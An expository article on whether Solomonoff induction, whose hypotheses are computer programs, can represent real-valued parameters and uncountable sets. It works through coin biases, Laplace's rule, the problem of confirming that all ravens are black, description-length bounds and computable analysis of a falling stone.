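# Can Solomonoff induction represent continuous quantities and uncountable sets?

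## What Solomonoff induction is, and what it means to represent a continuum

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict what comes next in a sequence of observations. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. The theory is a version of Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner gives each hypothesis a prior weight and then adjusts that weight according to how well the hypothesis fits the data. Bayesian inference does not specify which hypotheses to include or what prior weights to give them. Solomonoff included every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gave shorter programs more weight.

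Programs are finite texts, so they can all be arranged in one numbered list. The real numbers cannot be listed this way, and neither can the infinite sequences of observations that an investigator might face. Yet many quantities in science, such as the bias of a coin or the position of a planet, range over the real numbers. This raises the question of whether Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are programs, can represent a continuum at all, and whether its predictions are worse if it cannot. The answer depends largely on what "represent" means, and the word has at least four meanings here. Distinguishing them requires the definition of Solomonoff induction and a few facts about infinite sets.

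### Sequences, predictors and measures

In Solomonoff induction, the data are a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. At each step, the predictor has a finite string x of past bits and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. The restriction to bits excludes little, because text, images and instrument readings all have binary codes. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any inductive inference problem can be expressed as sequence prediction.

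A hypothesis assigns to every finite string the probability that the data begin with that string. For such an assignment μ to be consistent, it has to meet two conditions:

μ(empty string) = 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1) for every string x.

The second condition holds because data that begin with x must continue with a 0 or a 1. An assignment that meets both conditions is a measure. It predicts that the next bit after x is a 1 with probability μ(x1)/μ(x), usually written μ(1 | x). Multiplying the predicted probabilities of the successive bits of x gives back μ(x). A predictor and a measure are therefore two descriptions of the same object, provided that no string has probability zero (Sterkenburg 2018, *Universal Prediction*).

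The uniform measure gives every string of length n the probability 2^(−n), which models a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the measure gives a string with a heads and b tails the probability θ^a (1 − θ)^b. A deterministic measure gives probability 1 to every finite string that begins one particular infinite sequence, such as the binary digits of π, and 0 to every other string. Each measure is defined by the numbers it assigns to finite strings, and by a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, these numbers determine a unique probability distribution over the space of infinite sequences.

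From a list of measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, together with positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that sum to at most 1, a Bayesian forms the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The mixture's predictions are weighted averages of its hypotheses' predictions, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every bit. The construction needs a list of hypotheses, so we next consider which collections can be listed.

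### What fits into a list

A set is countable if some list contains all its members, each at a finite position. The finite binary strings are countable because they can be listed by length, starting with the empty string, then 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so on. Programs are finite strings, so they are countable too, and so is any collection of objects that each have their own program.

Georg Cantor proved with his diagonal argument that the infinite binary sequences are uncountable. If a list of such sequences starts with 0101…, 1111…, 0000… and 1001…, then the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on are 0, 1, 0, 1. Flipping these bits gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and continuing down the list in the same way produces a sequence that differs from the entry at position n in its bit n. This sequence is therefore not on the list. The argument works for every list,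 so no list contains all infinite binary sequences. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are also uncountable, since they correspond to these sequences through their binary expansions. Some have two expansions (one half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…), but there are only countably many such exceptions, so they don't affect the result.

Most real numbers therefore have no program. Those that do are the computable real numbers, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A real number r is computable if there is one program that, on input s, outputs a fraction within 2^(−s) of r. For example, a program can compute the square root of 2 by starting with the interval from 1 to 2 and repeatedly halving it, keeping the left half if the square of the midpoint exceeds 2 and the right half otherwise, until the interval is at most 2^(−s) wide. All fractions, π and e are also computable.

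One number that fails the test is the number r whose n-th binary digit is 1 if the n-th program in a list of all programs eventually stops, and 0 if it runs for ever. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops, so r is not computable. A program can still approximate r from below by starting with all digits at 0, running every program in parallel, and changing a digit to 1 whenever the corresponding program stops. The approximations rise towards r, but we can't tell at any stage how far below r they still are. Quantities that a program can approximate from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

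A measure is computable if one program can approximate the probability of every string to any requested precision. There are only countably many computable measures, so a Bayesian mixture over all of them exists. However, no program can list exactly these measures. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, first shows the difficulty for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that are defined for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function whose value at n is fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can list exactly these functions. A similar diagonal argument applies to the computable measures.

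Levin got around the obstacle by also admitting defective hypotheses. A program that prints predictions or data may at some point stop printing but keep running. If this happens after x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows this shortfall, with "at most" in place of "equals" in the two conditions on measures. A program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, because it can list all machines of the relevant type, including those that stop printing. This list includes all the computable measures.

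### The universal mixture in two forms

The universal mixture, M, has two definitions that look quite different. One starts from a universal machine U, a computer that can imitate every other. It reads its program bit by bit and prints output bits that it cannot take back. Feed it with random bits from a fair coin. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

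M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program p is minimal if it no longer prints x when any bits are removed from its end. Without this restriction, the sum would count p again for every possible string of useless bits added after it.

As a toy example, suppose that a machine has just three minimal programs whose output begins with 0101, of lengths 3, 5 and 5. Then M(0101) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. Suppose the program of length 3 prints a 0 next, one program of length 5 prints a 1, and the other prints nothing more. The prediction for 0 is 1/8 divided by 3/16, or 2/3, and the prediction for 1 is 1/6. These sum to 5/6 rather than 1 because the third program prints no next bit, and such missing probability is why M is a semimeasure. The short program has most of the influence on the prediction, even though nobody added a preference for simplicity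 by hand, because random coin tosses produce a given short program more often than a given long one.

The other definition is a Bayesian mixture of the kind above. Take the list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν and set

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all ν on the list.

Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another. A stream of coin tosses can therefore start with at most one of them, so the weights 2^(−K(ν)) sum to at most 1.

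The two definitions agree, even though one adds up deterministic programs and the other includes coins, dice and every other computable random process, because programs can use the random bits that the machine has not yet read. Consider a program of c bits that makes the machine copy all further input to the output. To print a given string x of length n, the machine needs those c bits followed by x, and the probability of that input is 2^(−c) · 2^(−n). The copying program thus contributes exactly the uniform measure, with a weight of 2^(−c). Other programs turn the incoming bits into tosses of a biased coin or more complex processes, so the sum over programs includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states that the definitions agree up to a constant factor. A stronger result, due to Wood, Sunehag and Hutter and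 later to Sterkenburg, is that the two definitions yield the same class of functions, as the universal machine varies in the first and the weights vary in the second.

M is a family of functions, one for each universal machine. Switching from one machine to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits and M by at most a fixed factor for those two machines. But Sterkenburg points out that, for a particular string, the ratio between two versions of M can be made arbitrarily large by choosing the machines. This choice matters a good deal to someone who wants a single correct prediction from a short string, but the mixture contains countably many hypotheses on every machine.

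M is lower semicomputable but not computable. Its predictions are ratios of two such quantities, so they are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each prediction, but the guesses may move up and down on the way. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no computable predictor could take M's place.

### Dominance, regret and error

Every quantity in the second definition of M is zero or positive, so dropping all terms of the sum but one can only make it smaller. Hence for every hypothesis ν in the class and every string x,

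M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

This property is called dominance. The factor 2^(−K(ν)) does not depend on the length of x. Two guarantees follow from dominance, and both hold exactly for the second definition of M and up to a constant number of bits for the first.

The simpler guarantee concerns log loss, a standard way to score probabilistic predictions. The loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that then occurred. A prediction of 1/2 costs one bit whatever happens, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. Because the step-by-step predictions multiply to μ(x), their losses add up to −log₂ μ(x). The regret of M against a computable predictor μ is the difference between the two totals, and dominance limits it at once:

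regret = −log₂ M(x) + log₂ μ(x) = log₂ (μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ).

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, then M loses at most 100 bits more than μ over the entire sequence. After a million observations, the extra loss averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. This bound holds for every sequence, including those that no program can generate, because its derivation makes no assumption about where the data come from.

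Constant regret means that M's total loss exceeds μ's by at most a constant, but their predictions need not converge on every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other, even though each has constant regret against the other.

The other guarantee does make an assumption about the source of the data, and gives convergence in return. Suppose that the bits come from a computable measure μ. At each step t, let hₜ be the squared Hellinger distance between the prediction of M and the true probabilities:

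hₜ = the sum over both possible next bits a of (√M(a | past) − √μ(a | past))².

This is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The proof that Hutter gives goes through the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)), where x is the data up to step n. By dominance this logarithm is never more than K(μ) ln 2, so its expected value cannot be either. The same expected value breaks up into a sum of one term for each step, the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the prediction of M. The relative entropy at a step is always at least as large as hₜ. Adding up over all steps, without any limit on their number, gives

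the sum of the expected values of hₜ ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 69, so the expected number of steps at which hₜ exceeds 0.01 is at most about 6,900. An infinite sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so with probability 1 the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved the original version of this theorem in 1978, using the squared difference between the two probabilities. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) lists several other distances for which the same bound holds. A counting argument shows that for most sources, errors on the order of K(μ) are unavoidable, whatever the prior. The bound does not restrict when the errors occur, so a source that behaves simply for a billion steps and then changes can still cause a bad prediction when it changes.

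The error bound assumes that the data come from a computable source, and opinions differ on how plausible that is. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the assumption very weak because, they argue, every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. Sterkenburg himself finds the thesis that nature is computable hard to evaluate. If it is false, the error bound no longer applies, but the regret bound still does, since it compares M only with other predictors. The difference between the two guarantees therefore matters for hypotheses that no program can express.

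### Why most members of a continuum must have zero weight

Solomonoff's prior gives positive weight to each hypothesis that has a program and zero to every other. For a family of hypotheses with a real-valued parameter θ, Hutter sets the weight at 2^(−K(θ)) if θ is computable and at 0 if it is not. No prior, whether or not it is based on programs, can give positive weight to every real number.

If each member of a set, however large, has a nonnegative real weight, and the weights total at most 1, then only countably many members can have positive weight. For any positive whole number n, at most n members can weigh 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would together weigh at least (n + 1)/n, which is greater than 1. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some n. We can therefore list all the members with positive weight by starting with those that weigh 1 or more, then adding those that weigh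 1/2 or more, then 1/3 or more, and so on, skipping repeats. Each stage adds only finitely many members, and every member with positive weight appears at some stage.

The proof requires only that the weights are real numbers with a finite total, so it applies to every Bayesian prior over every uncountable set, whether or not the prior is defined using computers. For example, if a statistician uses a uniform density over all possible biases of a coin, the interval from a to b gets weight b − a, but each exact bias, including 1/2, gets zero. This prior is stricter than Solomonoff's in that it gives no single hypothesis positive weight. Solomonoff's prior is distinctive in which countable set of hypotheses it favours, namely those with programs.

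Zero weight is permanent. By Bayes' rule the weight of a hypothesis ν after the data x is

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / M(x).

If w(ν) is zero, the product is zero for every x. The denominator M(x) is positive for every finite string, because the mixture includes the uniform measure and dominates it. Hutter illustrates the rule with the hypothesis that all ravens are black, using a uniform prior over the fraction of ravens that are black. This hypothesis is the single point 1, which has prior probability zero, so its probability is still zero after a million ravens, all of them black. The hypothesis that at least 99 per cent of ravens are black covers an interval, and its probability passes 99 per cent after about 500 black ravens.

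The example also shows that giving a hypothesis zero weight can have little effect on prediction. Someone who uses the even spread will come to expect black ravens with near certainty, while giving no credence to the exact hypothesis that is true. Similarly, M assigns a positive probability to every finite beginning of every infinite sequence, including sequences that no program generates. The data can therefore have positive probability even when the mixture excludes the hypothesis that describes them exactly.

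### Four senses of "represent"

In one sense, to represent a quantity is to have a single program that can compute it to any precision. Such programs exist for π and the square root of 2. Numbers with such a program are called computable real numbers, and there are only countably many of them, so in this sense a Solomonoff predictor can represent only countably many points of the continuum. A non-computable number can still be approximated. Some fraction lies within a millionth of it, for example, and a program can compute that fraction. A closer fraction has a different program, usually a longer one, and no single program computes the number to every precision.

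Representing a continuum can also mean giving a distribution over it. The uniform measure is a distribution over all infinite binary sequences, of which there are uncountably many, and a very short program can compute it. It assigns probability 2^(−n) to the set of sequences that begin with a given string of n bits, so the sequences that begin with 01 have probability 1/4. Each single infinite sequence has probability zero, because 2^(−n) approaches zero as n grows. Measures with this property are called continuous, and Sterkenburg contrasts them with atomic measures, which give positive probability to some individual sequence. A program can define measures of either kind, so a computable hypothesis can cover an uncountable set of possible outcomes.

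A much stronger requirement is that each member of the continuum have its own weight, so that evidence can confirm it as a separate hypothesis. The counting proof rules this out for every prior. A deterministic hypothesis for the digits of π has its own weight in M, and the error bound applies to it with its own value of K, but a non-computable sequence has no such weight. It is easy to confuse a distribution over a set with a weight for each member, because a density can assign a positive number to every point. However, only the integral of the density over an interval is a probability.

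Finally, one can represent the continuum by stating something about it, for instance that it is uncountable. This statement and Cantor's proof of it are both finite texts, so a program can print them and, given a formal version of the proof, check every step. The program doesn't need to compute any real number or assign a probability to anything. Similarly, a single number can have an exact definition even if no program computes it. An example is the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

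## A coin whose bias can be any real number

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ on each flip, independently of the other flips, where θ can be any real number from 0 to 1. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a string x of n flips with a heads and b tails has probability μ_θ(x) = θ^a (1 − θ)^b. If θ is computable, μ_θ is one of the hypotheses in M. If θ is not computable, no program can compute μ_θ, because μ_θ(1) = θ, so μ_θ has zero weight, which no number of flips can raise. A uniformly random θ is non-computable with probability 1.

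### A density and a discrete prior

Thomas Bayes treated the unknown bias by assuming a uniform density over θ. The probability of a string is then the average of μ_θ(x) over all biases:

ξ(x) = ∫₀¹ θ^a (1 − θ)^b dθ = a! b! / (n + 1)!

For the flips 1101, this gives 3! · 1! / 5! = 1/20. The predicted probability that the next flip is heads is

ξ(1 | x) = ξ(x1)/ξ(x) = (a + 1)/(n + 2),

which is 4/6 after 1101. This formula is Laplace's rule, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the chance that the sun would not rise the next day. He believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and so arrived at 1 in 1,826,215. In this section, ξ always stands for this mixture, the Laplace mixture.

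Hutter's discrete prior instead gives each computable bias θ a weight of 2^(−K(θ)), so biases with short descriptions get more weight. A bias of 1/2 or 1/6, for example, gets far more than one with forty arbitrary decimals. The prior still gives positive weight to every interval of biases, however short, because each interval contains fractions.

One argument for the discrete prior is that a uniform density depends on how we label the biases. If the density is uniform over θ, the probability that θ is below 1/4 is 1/4, but if it is uniform over √θ, that probability is 1/2. A uniform density also depends on how we divide outcomes into categories. Hutter considers an observer of birds who first records only "black" or "not black", and later splits "not black" into "white" and "coloured". A uniform density over the proportions gives the first bird a probability of 1/2 of being black with two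 categories, but 1/3 with three. The weights 2^(−K(θ)) are approximately invariant to such changes. A short program converts one description into the other, so the weights change by at most a constant factor, though that factor may not be small.

### One program for every bias

The Laplace mixture averages over uncountably many biases, most of them non-computable, but every probability it assigns is a rational number. For a sequence of n flips with a heads and b tails, a short program can count the heads and tails and compute a! b! / (n + 1)!. Integrating over θ removes it from the formula, so the program never needs the digits of any particular bias.

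This program defines a distribution over the whole continuum of biases. For n flips, there are n!/(a! b!) strings with a heads and b tails, and each has probability a! b!/(n + 1)!. Every possible number of heads therefore has the same total probability, 1/(n + 1). For 1,000 flips, each number of heads from 0 to 1,000 has probability 1/1,001. In the limit of infinitely many flips, the proportion of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

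Since ξ is a computable measure, it is a hypothesis in M, with weight 2^(−K(ξ)). Hutter uses this fact to show that M can predict a coin whose bias is not computable. The argument combines two inequalities:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ξ)) · ξ(x) and ξ(x) ≥ μ_θ(x)/(n + 1).

The first is dominance. For the second, note that n!/(a! b!) · μ_θ(x) is the probability that a coin with bias θ gives exactly a heads in n flips. No probability exceeds 1, so μ_θ(x) is at most a! b!/n!, which is (n + 1) · ξ(x). Together, the inequalities give

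M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ξ)) · μ_θ(x)/(n + 1)

for every θ, computable or not. In terms of log loss, M loses at most K(ξ) + log₂(n + 1) bits more than a predictor who knows θ exactly. No program could make that predictor's forecasts to arbitrary precision, but M's disadvantage grows only logarithmically with the number of flips.

### The cost of a real parameter

For most data, the Laplace mixture does better than its worst case of log₂(n + 1) extra bits. If 700 of 1,000 flips are heads, the best single bias in hindsight is 0.7. Predicting with that bias from the start gives a total log loss of 881.3 bits, and the Laplace mixture loses about 4.8 bits more. With 700,000 heads in 1,000,000 flips, the best bias loses about 881,291 bits and the mixture about 9.8 bits more, so a thousand times as much data adds only 5 bits to the difference. The true θ can't fit the data better than the best bias in hindsight,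 so the mixture's extra loss relative to the true θ is no greater than these differences.

When the proportion of heads, θ̂, is neither 0 nor 1, Stirling's formula for factorials shows that the difference is approximately

½ log₂ n − ½ log₂(2π θ̂(1 − θ̂)) bits.

Hutter explains the half logarithm by how precisely the data can determine the bias. After n flips, only biases within order 1/√n of θ̂ still fit well. For 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the effective width of this band is about 0.036. A uniform density gives the band a weight of 0.036, so the mixture assigns the data about 1/28 of the probability that the best bias does, a loss of 4.8 bits. For a million flips with the same share of heads, the band is about 0.00115 wide, and the loss is 9.8 bits.

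The same reasoning applies to smooth families with d real parameters. The well-fitting region has a volume of order (1/√n)^d, so the extra loss is about (d/2) log₂ n bits. Hutter's bound covers, for example, a weather model with one probability of rain after a wet day and another after a dry day. With these two parameters, the extra loss is about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits after a million days, plus a constant that depends on the density and on how sharply the probabilities change with the parameters.

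Methods other than averaging over a density also lose about half a logarithm per parameter. Log loss corresponds to the length of a compressed file, so we can compare predictors with codes. A two-part code first states the parameters, rounded to a suitable precision, and then uses them to encode the data. In *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, Roos says that stating k parameters adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits when the rounding is optimal. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) show that codes based on mixtures, on step-by-step prediction and on the best parameters in hindsight all achieve the same optimum, up to terms that vanish as the data grow.

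The bound on M's extra loss also includes K(ξ), the length of the shortest program for the Laplace mixture. If K(ξ) were 100 bits, the bound would be 104.8 bits after 1,000 flips and 109.8 bits after 1,000,000, or about 0.1 and 0.0001 bits per flip. Hutter concludes that M is at least as good as every predictor that mixes a family of hypotheses with a computable density, but this ignores the constant K(ξ). After ten flips, the constant can be much larger than the information in the flips. Someone who knows that the data come from a coin does better to start with Laplace's rule, or to give the universal machine this knowledge as an additional input, which makes the relevant program shorter.

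For a computable bias, M loses at most K(μ_θ) bits, however long the sequence. The bound from the Laplace mixture also holds, and which of the two is smaller can change as the data accumulate. Suppose the program for a coin with θ = 0.7 is 20 bits longer than the program for the Laplace mixture. If the proportion of heads stays at 70 per cent, the constant bound becomes the smaller one only after about 1.5 trillion flips. Until then, the guarantee for this computable bias is no better than the guarantee for a nearby non-computable bias.

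A small total loss also implies small errors in the predicted probabilities. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, extends his convergence theorem to dominance factors that shrink as the data grow. If a predictor gives every string of length n at least α(n) times its true probability, then the expected sum of its squared errors over n steps is at most ½ ln(1/α(n)). For M and a coin of any bias, α(n) can be 2^(−K(ξ))/(n + 1). With K(ξ) = 100 and a million flips, the sum is at most about 42, so a typical error in the probability of heads is about 0.006. For a non-computable θ, this bound grows without limit, so it doesn't prove that the individual errors converge to zero, but the average squared error must.

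We can prove more for most biases by treating the Laplace mixture ξ as the true source. Since ξ is computable, the original error bound implies that M's predictions converge to those of Laplace's rule with ξ-probability 1. The probability ξ gives an event is the average of its probabilities under each bias θ, and this average can be 1 only if the event has probability 1 for almost every θ, meaning every θ outside a set of total length zero. Laplace's rule converges to θ by the law of large numbers, so for almost every θ, M's predictions also converge to θ with probability 1.

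A similar argument shows that M cannot avoid the ½ log₂ n loss for typical biases. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) states a theorem of Levin's about Martin-Löf random sequences, which are those that pass every effective statistical test for a given measure. For a computable measure μ, they are the sequences on which M(x) never exceeds a fixed multiple of μ(x), and they have μ-probability 1. When μ is the Laplace mixture, this implies that for almost every θ, M's advantage over Laplace's rule stays below some finite number of bits. M must therefore also lose about ½ log₂ n bits to a predictor who knows θ.

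### Where the posterior weight goes

When the true bias has zero weight, Bayes' rule distributes the weight among other hypotheses. For two single biases θ₁ and θ₂, Hutter derives the posterior ratio from the relative entropy

D(θ̂ ‖ θ) = θ̂ log₂(θ̂/θ) + (1 − θ̂) log₂((1 − θ̂)/(1 − θ)),

which is the number of bits per flip that θ loses to the observed proportion θ̂. After n flips, the ratio of the weight of θ₁ to that of θ₂ is the prior ratio times 2^(n[D(θ̂ ‖ θ₂) − D(θ̂ ‖ θ₁)]). Even a slight advantage in fit therefore outweighs any fixed difference in prior weight, given enough flips.

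For example, the bias could be a non-computable number that begins 0.731600. The table shows how many bits, on average, a predictor loses by using each of three rounded values instead of the true bias.

| Hypothesis | 1,000 flips | 1,000,000 flips | 100,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.7 | 3.5 | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| θ = 0.73 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 940 |
| θ = 0.732 | 0.0006 | 0.6 | 59 |

Each extra decimal digit adds roughly 3.3 bits to the description. The hypothesis 0.73 fits better than 0.7 by enough to offset its extra digit after about 950 flips, and 0.732 overtakes 0.73 after about 380,000. The proof in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* uses the same comparison, in which a more complex bias overtakes a simpler one once its advantage in fit per flip, multiplied by the number of flips, exceeds the difference in complexity. Since no finite program produces all the digits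 of the true bias, this process continues forever, with each approximation gaining weight for a while and then losing it to a longer one.

The approximations work because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to every real bias. Hutter shows what can go wrong with a prior that lacks this property. Suppose a mixture contains only the biases 1/4 and 3/4, with equal weights, and the flips alternate tails, heads, tails, heads for ever. After each pair of flips the two hypotheses fit equally well, so the mixture predicts heads with probability 1/2. After the next tail it predicts heads with probability 3/8, and it never settles on either bias.

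The Laplace mixture also holds some of the weight. It does not have to specify any digits, but it loses about ½ log₂ n bits because it covers all biases. For a typical non-computable θ, the ratio of the combined weight of all single-bias hypotheses to that of the Laplace mixture tends to zero. This is because only biases within a narrowing band around θ continue to fit the data, and for almost every θ, the total discrete weight in the band shrinks faster than the band's width. M also contains mixtures with other computable densities, and these keep a share of the weight if the density is positive and continuous at θ. M therefore ends up describing a typical coin mainly by distributions over the continuum.

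The approximations do better for some non-computable biases, such as the number r from the previous section, whose binary digits record which programs halt. Given k and the number of programs among the first k that halt, we can find the first k digits by running these programs in parallel until that many have stopped, since the others never will. Writing down both numbers takes on the order of log₂ k bits, whereas k typical digits take about k bits. For n flips, M needs about ½ log₂ n binary digits of the bias, so its extra loss on a coin with bias r grows no faster than log log n. This is much slower than for a typical bias, even though no program can compute r to arbitrary precision. The extra loss depends on how briefly a program can specify each approximation, and computability of the bias guarantees only that this loss is bounded.

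### Confirming that all ravens are black

For some biases, the uniform density loses more than about ½ log₂ n bits over n flips. If each raven is a coin flip, with 1 for black, and all n ravens so far are black, the hypothesis θ = 1 gives these data probability 1, while the Laplace mixture gives them 1/(n + 1). The mixture loses log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 ravens and 20 bits for a million. This is roughly twice the loss at a bias like 0.7.

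The uniform density also keeps the probability of θ = 1 at zero. Hutter considers a second reading, in which "all ravens are black" is a statement about ravens rather than about the unobservable θ. After n black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that the next k ravens are all black. For any fixed k this approaches 1 as n grows, but for any fixed n it approaches 0 as k grows, so the statement that all future ravens are black still has probability zero.

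Assuming a finite number of ravens does not help much either. If there are N ravens, the probability that all are black, after observing n black ones, is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For 1,000 observed ravens out of a million, this is only about 0.1 per cent. The philosopher Patrick Maher claimed that the axioms of probability alone can solve the problem of confirming generalisations. Rathmanner and Hutter reject this as clearly unsatisfactory. Hutter's calculation for finite populations supports them, since scientists accept such generalisations after observing only a tiny fraction of the cases.

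The remedy is to give the point θ = 1 a positive weight. Suppose that half of the prior weight is on θ = 1, and the uniform density has the other half. The probability of n black ravens is then

½ · 1 + ½ · 1/(n + 1) = ½ · (n + 2)/(n + 1),

and Bayes' rule gives θ = 1 the posterior probability

½ / [½ · (n + 2)/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that θ = 1 is 99.9 per cent. The probability that the next raven is not black falls to 1/(n + 2)², or about one in a million, compared with 1/(n + 2), or about one in a thousand, for the uniform density alone. If a white raven does turn up, the weight of θ = 1 drops to zero and the predictions are the same as if the prior had been uniform. The point weight adds at most one bit to the total log loss compared with the uniform density, and can reduce it by any number of bits if the generalisation is true.

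Other exact values can gain support in the same way, though more slowly. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, the data favour θ = 1/2 over the Laplace mixture by about 25 to 1, and 500,000 heads in a million flips favour it by about 800 to 1. To allow for such cases, the prior would need point weights on 1/2, on 1/6 for dice, and on any other value a theory might predict. Hutter regards putting positive weight on all computable biases as the natural extension of this idea.

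M also includes hypotheses outside the coin model, such as that ravens are black up to a certain number and then change. Hutter proves that after n black ravens, M's probability for a non-black one is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(n)). This is at most of order 1/n for most n, but it is higher when n has a short description, as round numbers such as 2^20 do. The slight increase at these numbers looks odd, but Hutter points out that engineers expected software failures on 1 January 2000 for a comparable reason. M's probabilities for an exception, summed over all n, have a finite total, and M comes to give a probability close to 1 to the statement that all later ravens are black. Under Laplace's rule, the corresponding probabilities, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, add up to infinity, so the rule gives that statement probability zero.

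### Whether a density must be added to the prior

One could extend the prior that puts half its weight on a point and half on a density to coins in general by combining the weights 2^(−K(θ)) with a uniform density. Exact hypotheses could then gain support, while the non-computable biases would keep a positive density. Hutter says that this is possible but not necessary. He is clearly right for M, because M already contains the Laplace mixture as a hypothesis, and adding it again would change only its weight.

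The remark is less obvious if the hypotheses are restricted to coins with a single computable bias. Such a prior contains no density, so it can predict a non-computable coin only through approximations. An approximation to k binary places takes at most about k + 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant, where the logarithmic term specifies the number of places. With k near ½ log₂ n, the total is the usual half logarithm plus a term of order log log n. For a million flips, k is about 10, and the extra term is at most 6 or 7 bits. Leaving out the density therefore adds bits for typical biases, but few compared with the number of flips.

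### From coins to densities in general

The trade-off between digits and fit also applies to sources with no finite number of parameters, such as an unknown distribution of measurements that could have almost any shape. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, study an estimator that chooses the density with the shortest total description of density and data. They introduce a quantity called the index of resolvability, and prove that it bounds both the estimator's rate of convergence and the excess length of the description. As Barron and Cover give it in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (1991), the index is

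Rₙ(p) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p ‖ q)].

Here p is the true density, n is the number of observations, q ranges over the candidate densities, L(q) is the length of q's description, and D(p ‖ q) is the relative entropy, which measures how far q is from p. The first term is large for complex candidates, and the second is large for crude ones. As n grows, the first term shrinks, so the minimum moves to candidates that are more complex and closer to p. The true density need not be among the candidates.

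The corresponding bound for a Bayesian mixture follows from dominance. If each candidate q has a weight of 2^(−L(q)), the mixture's log loss exceeds q's by at most L(q) bits. The expected log loss of q exceeds that of the true distribution p by n · D(p ‖ q) bits. The mixture's expected log loss therefore exceeds that of p by at most L(q) + n · D(p ‖ q) bits. This holds for every candidate, so we can minimize over q, and dividing by n gives Barron and Cover's index.

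For the coin with a bias that begins 0.731600, the number of decimals that gives the smallest total depends on the number of flips. Each decimal adds 3.3 bits, and poor fit adds more. Ignoring the fixed part of the description, the totals for a million flips are about 16.0 bits for 0.73, 10.6 for 0.732 and 13.3 for 0.7316. The three-digit value is best, even though the four-digit value is more accurate. With 100 million flips, the three-digit value would lose 59 bits through poor fit, far more than the 3.3 bits needed for a fourth digit, so the four-digit value would be better.

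Barron applied the index to artificial neural networks, where it combines the network's complexity, the sample size and the error of the best approximation by a network of a given size. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, later derived a general inequality that improves some of the classical results on such estimators.

The index approaches zero as n grows if some candidates come arbitrarily close to the truth in relative entropy. Otherwise, it cannot fall below the remaining distance. A mixture of just the biases 1/4 and 3/4 loses about 0.21 bits per flip on a fair coin, however many flips there are. M's candidates include every computable density, so a non-computable density causes no lasting loss per observation if computable ones come arbitrarily close to it in relative entropy. Hutter states a more general condition that doesn't require independent observations. If some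 computable predictor's expected extra loss relative to the true source grows more slowly than the number of observations, then M's does too.

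## A physical law with continuous quantities

A coin's bias is one real number that stays the same from flip to flip. Laws of physics usually relate several real-valued quantities that change, such as the distance a stone has fallen and the time since someone dropped it. A program can store only finitely many digits of a distance or a time at once, but it can compute the distance as precisely as a prediction requires if it can obtain the time precisely enough.

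### Computing a law to any requested precision

Near the ground, a stone that starts from rest falls about 4.9t² metres in t seconds. During the first second, an error in the time leads to an error in the distance that is at most 9.8 times as large, because

|4.9t² − 4.9s²| = 4.9(t + s)|t − s| ≤ 9.8|t − s|

when t and s are between 0 and 1. To give the distance to within a millimetre, a program therefore needs the time to within a ten-thousandth of a second. To give it to within a micrometre, it needs the time to within a ten-millionth of a second. One short program covers both cases: it divides the permitted error by 10, reads the time to that precision and applies the formula.

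Computable analysis is the branch of mathematics that studies such programs. It describes a real number x by a name, which is a sequence of fractions q₀, q₁, q₂, … with |qᵢ − x| < 2^(−i) for every i. A function f is computable if a single program turns every name of every x in the domain of f into a name of f(x).
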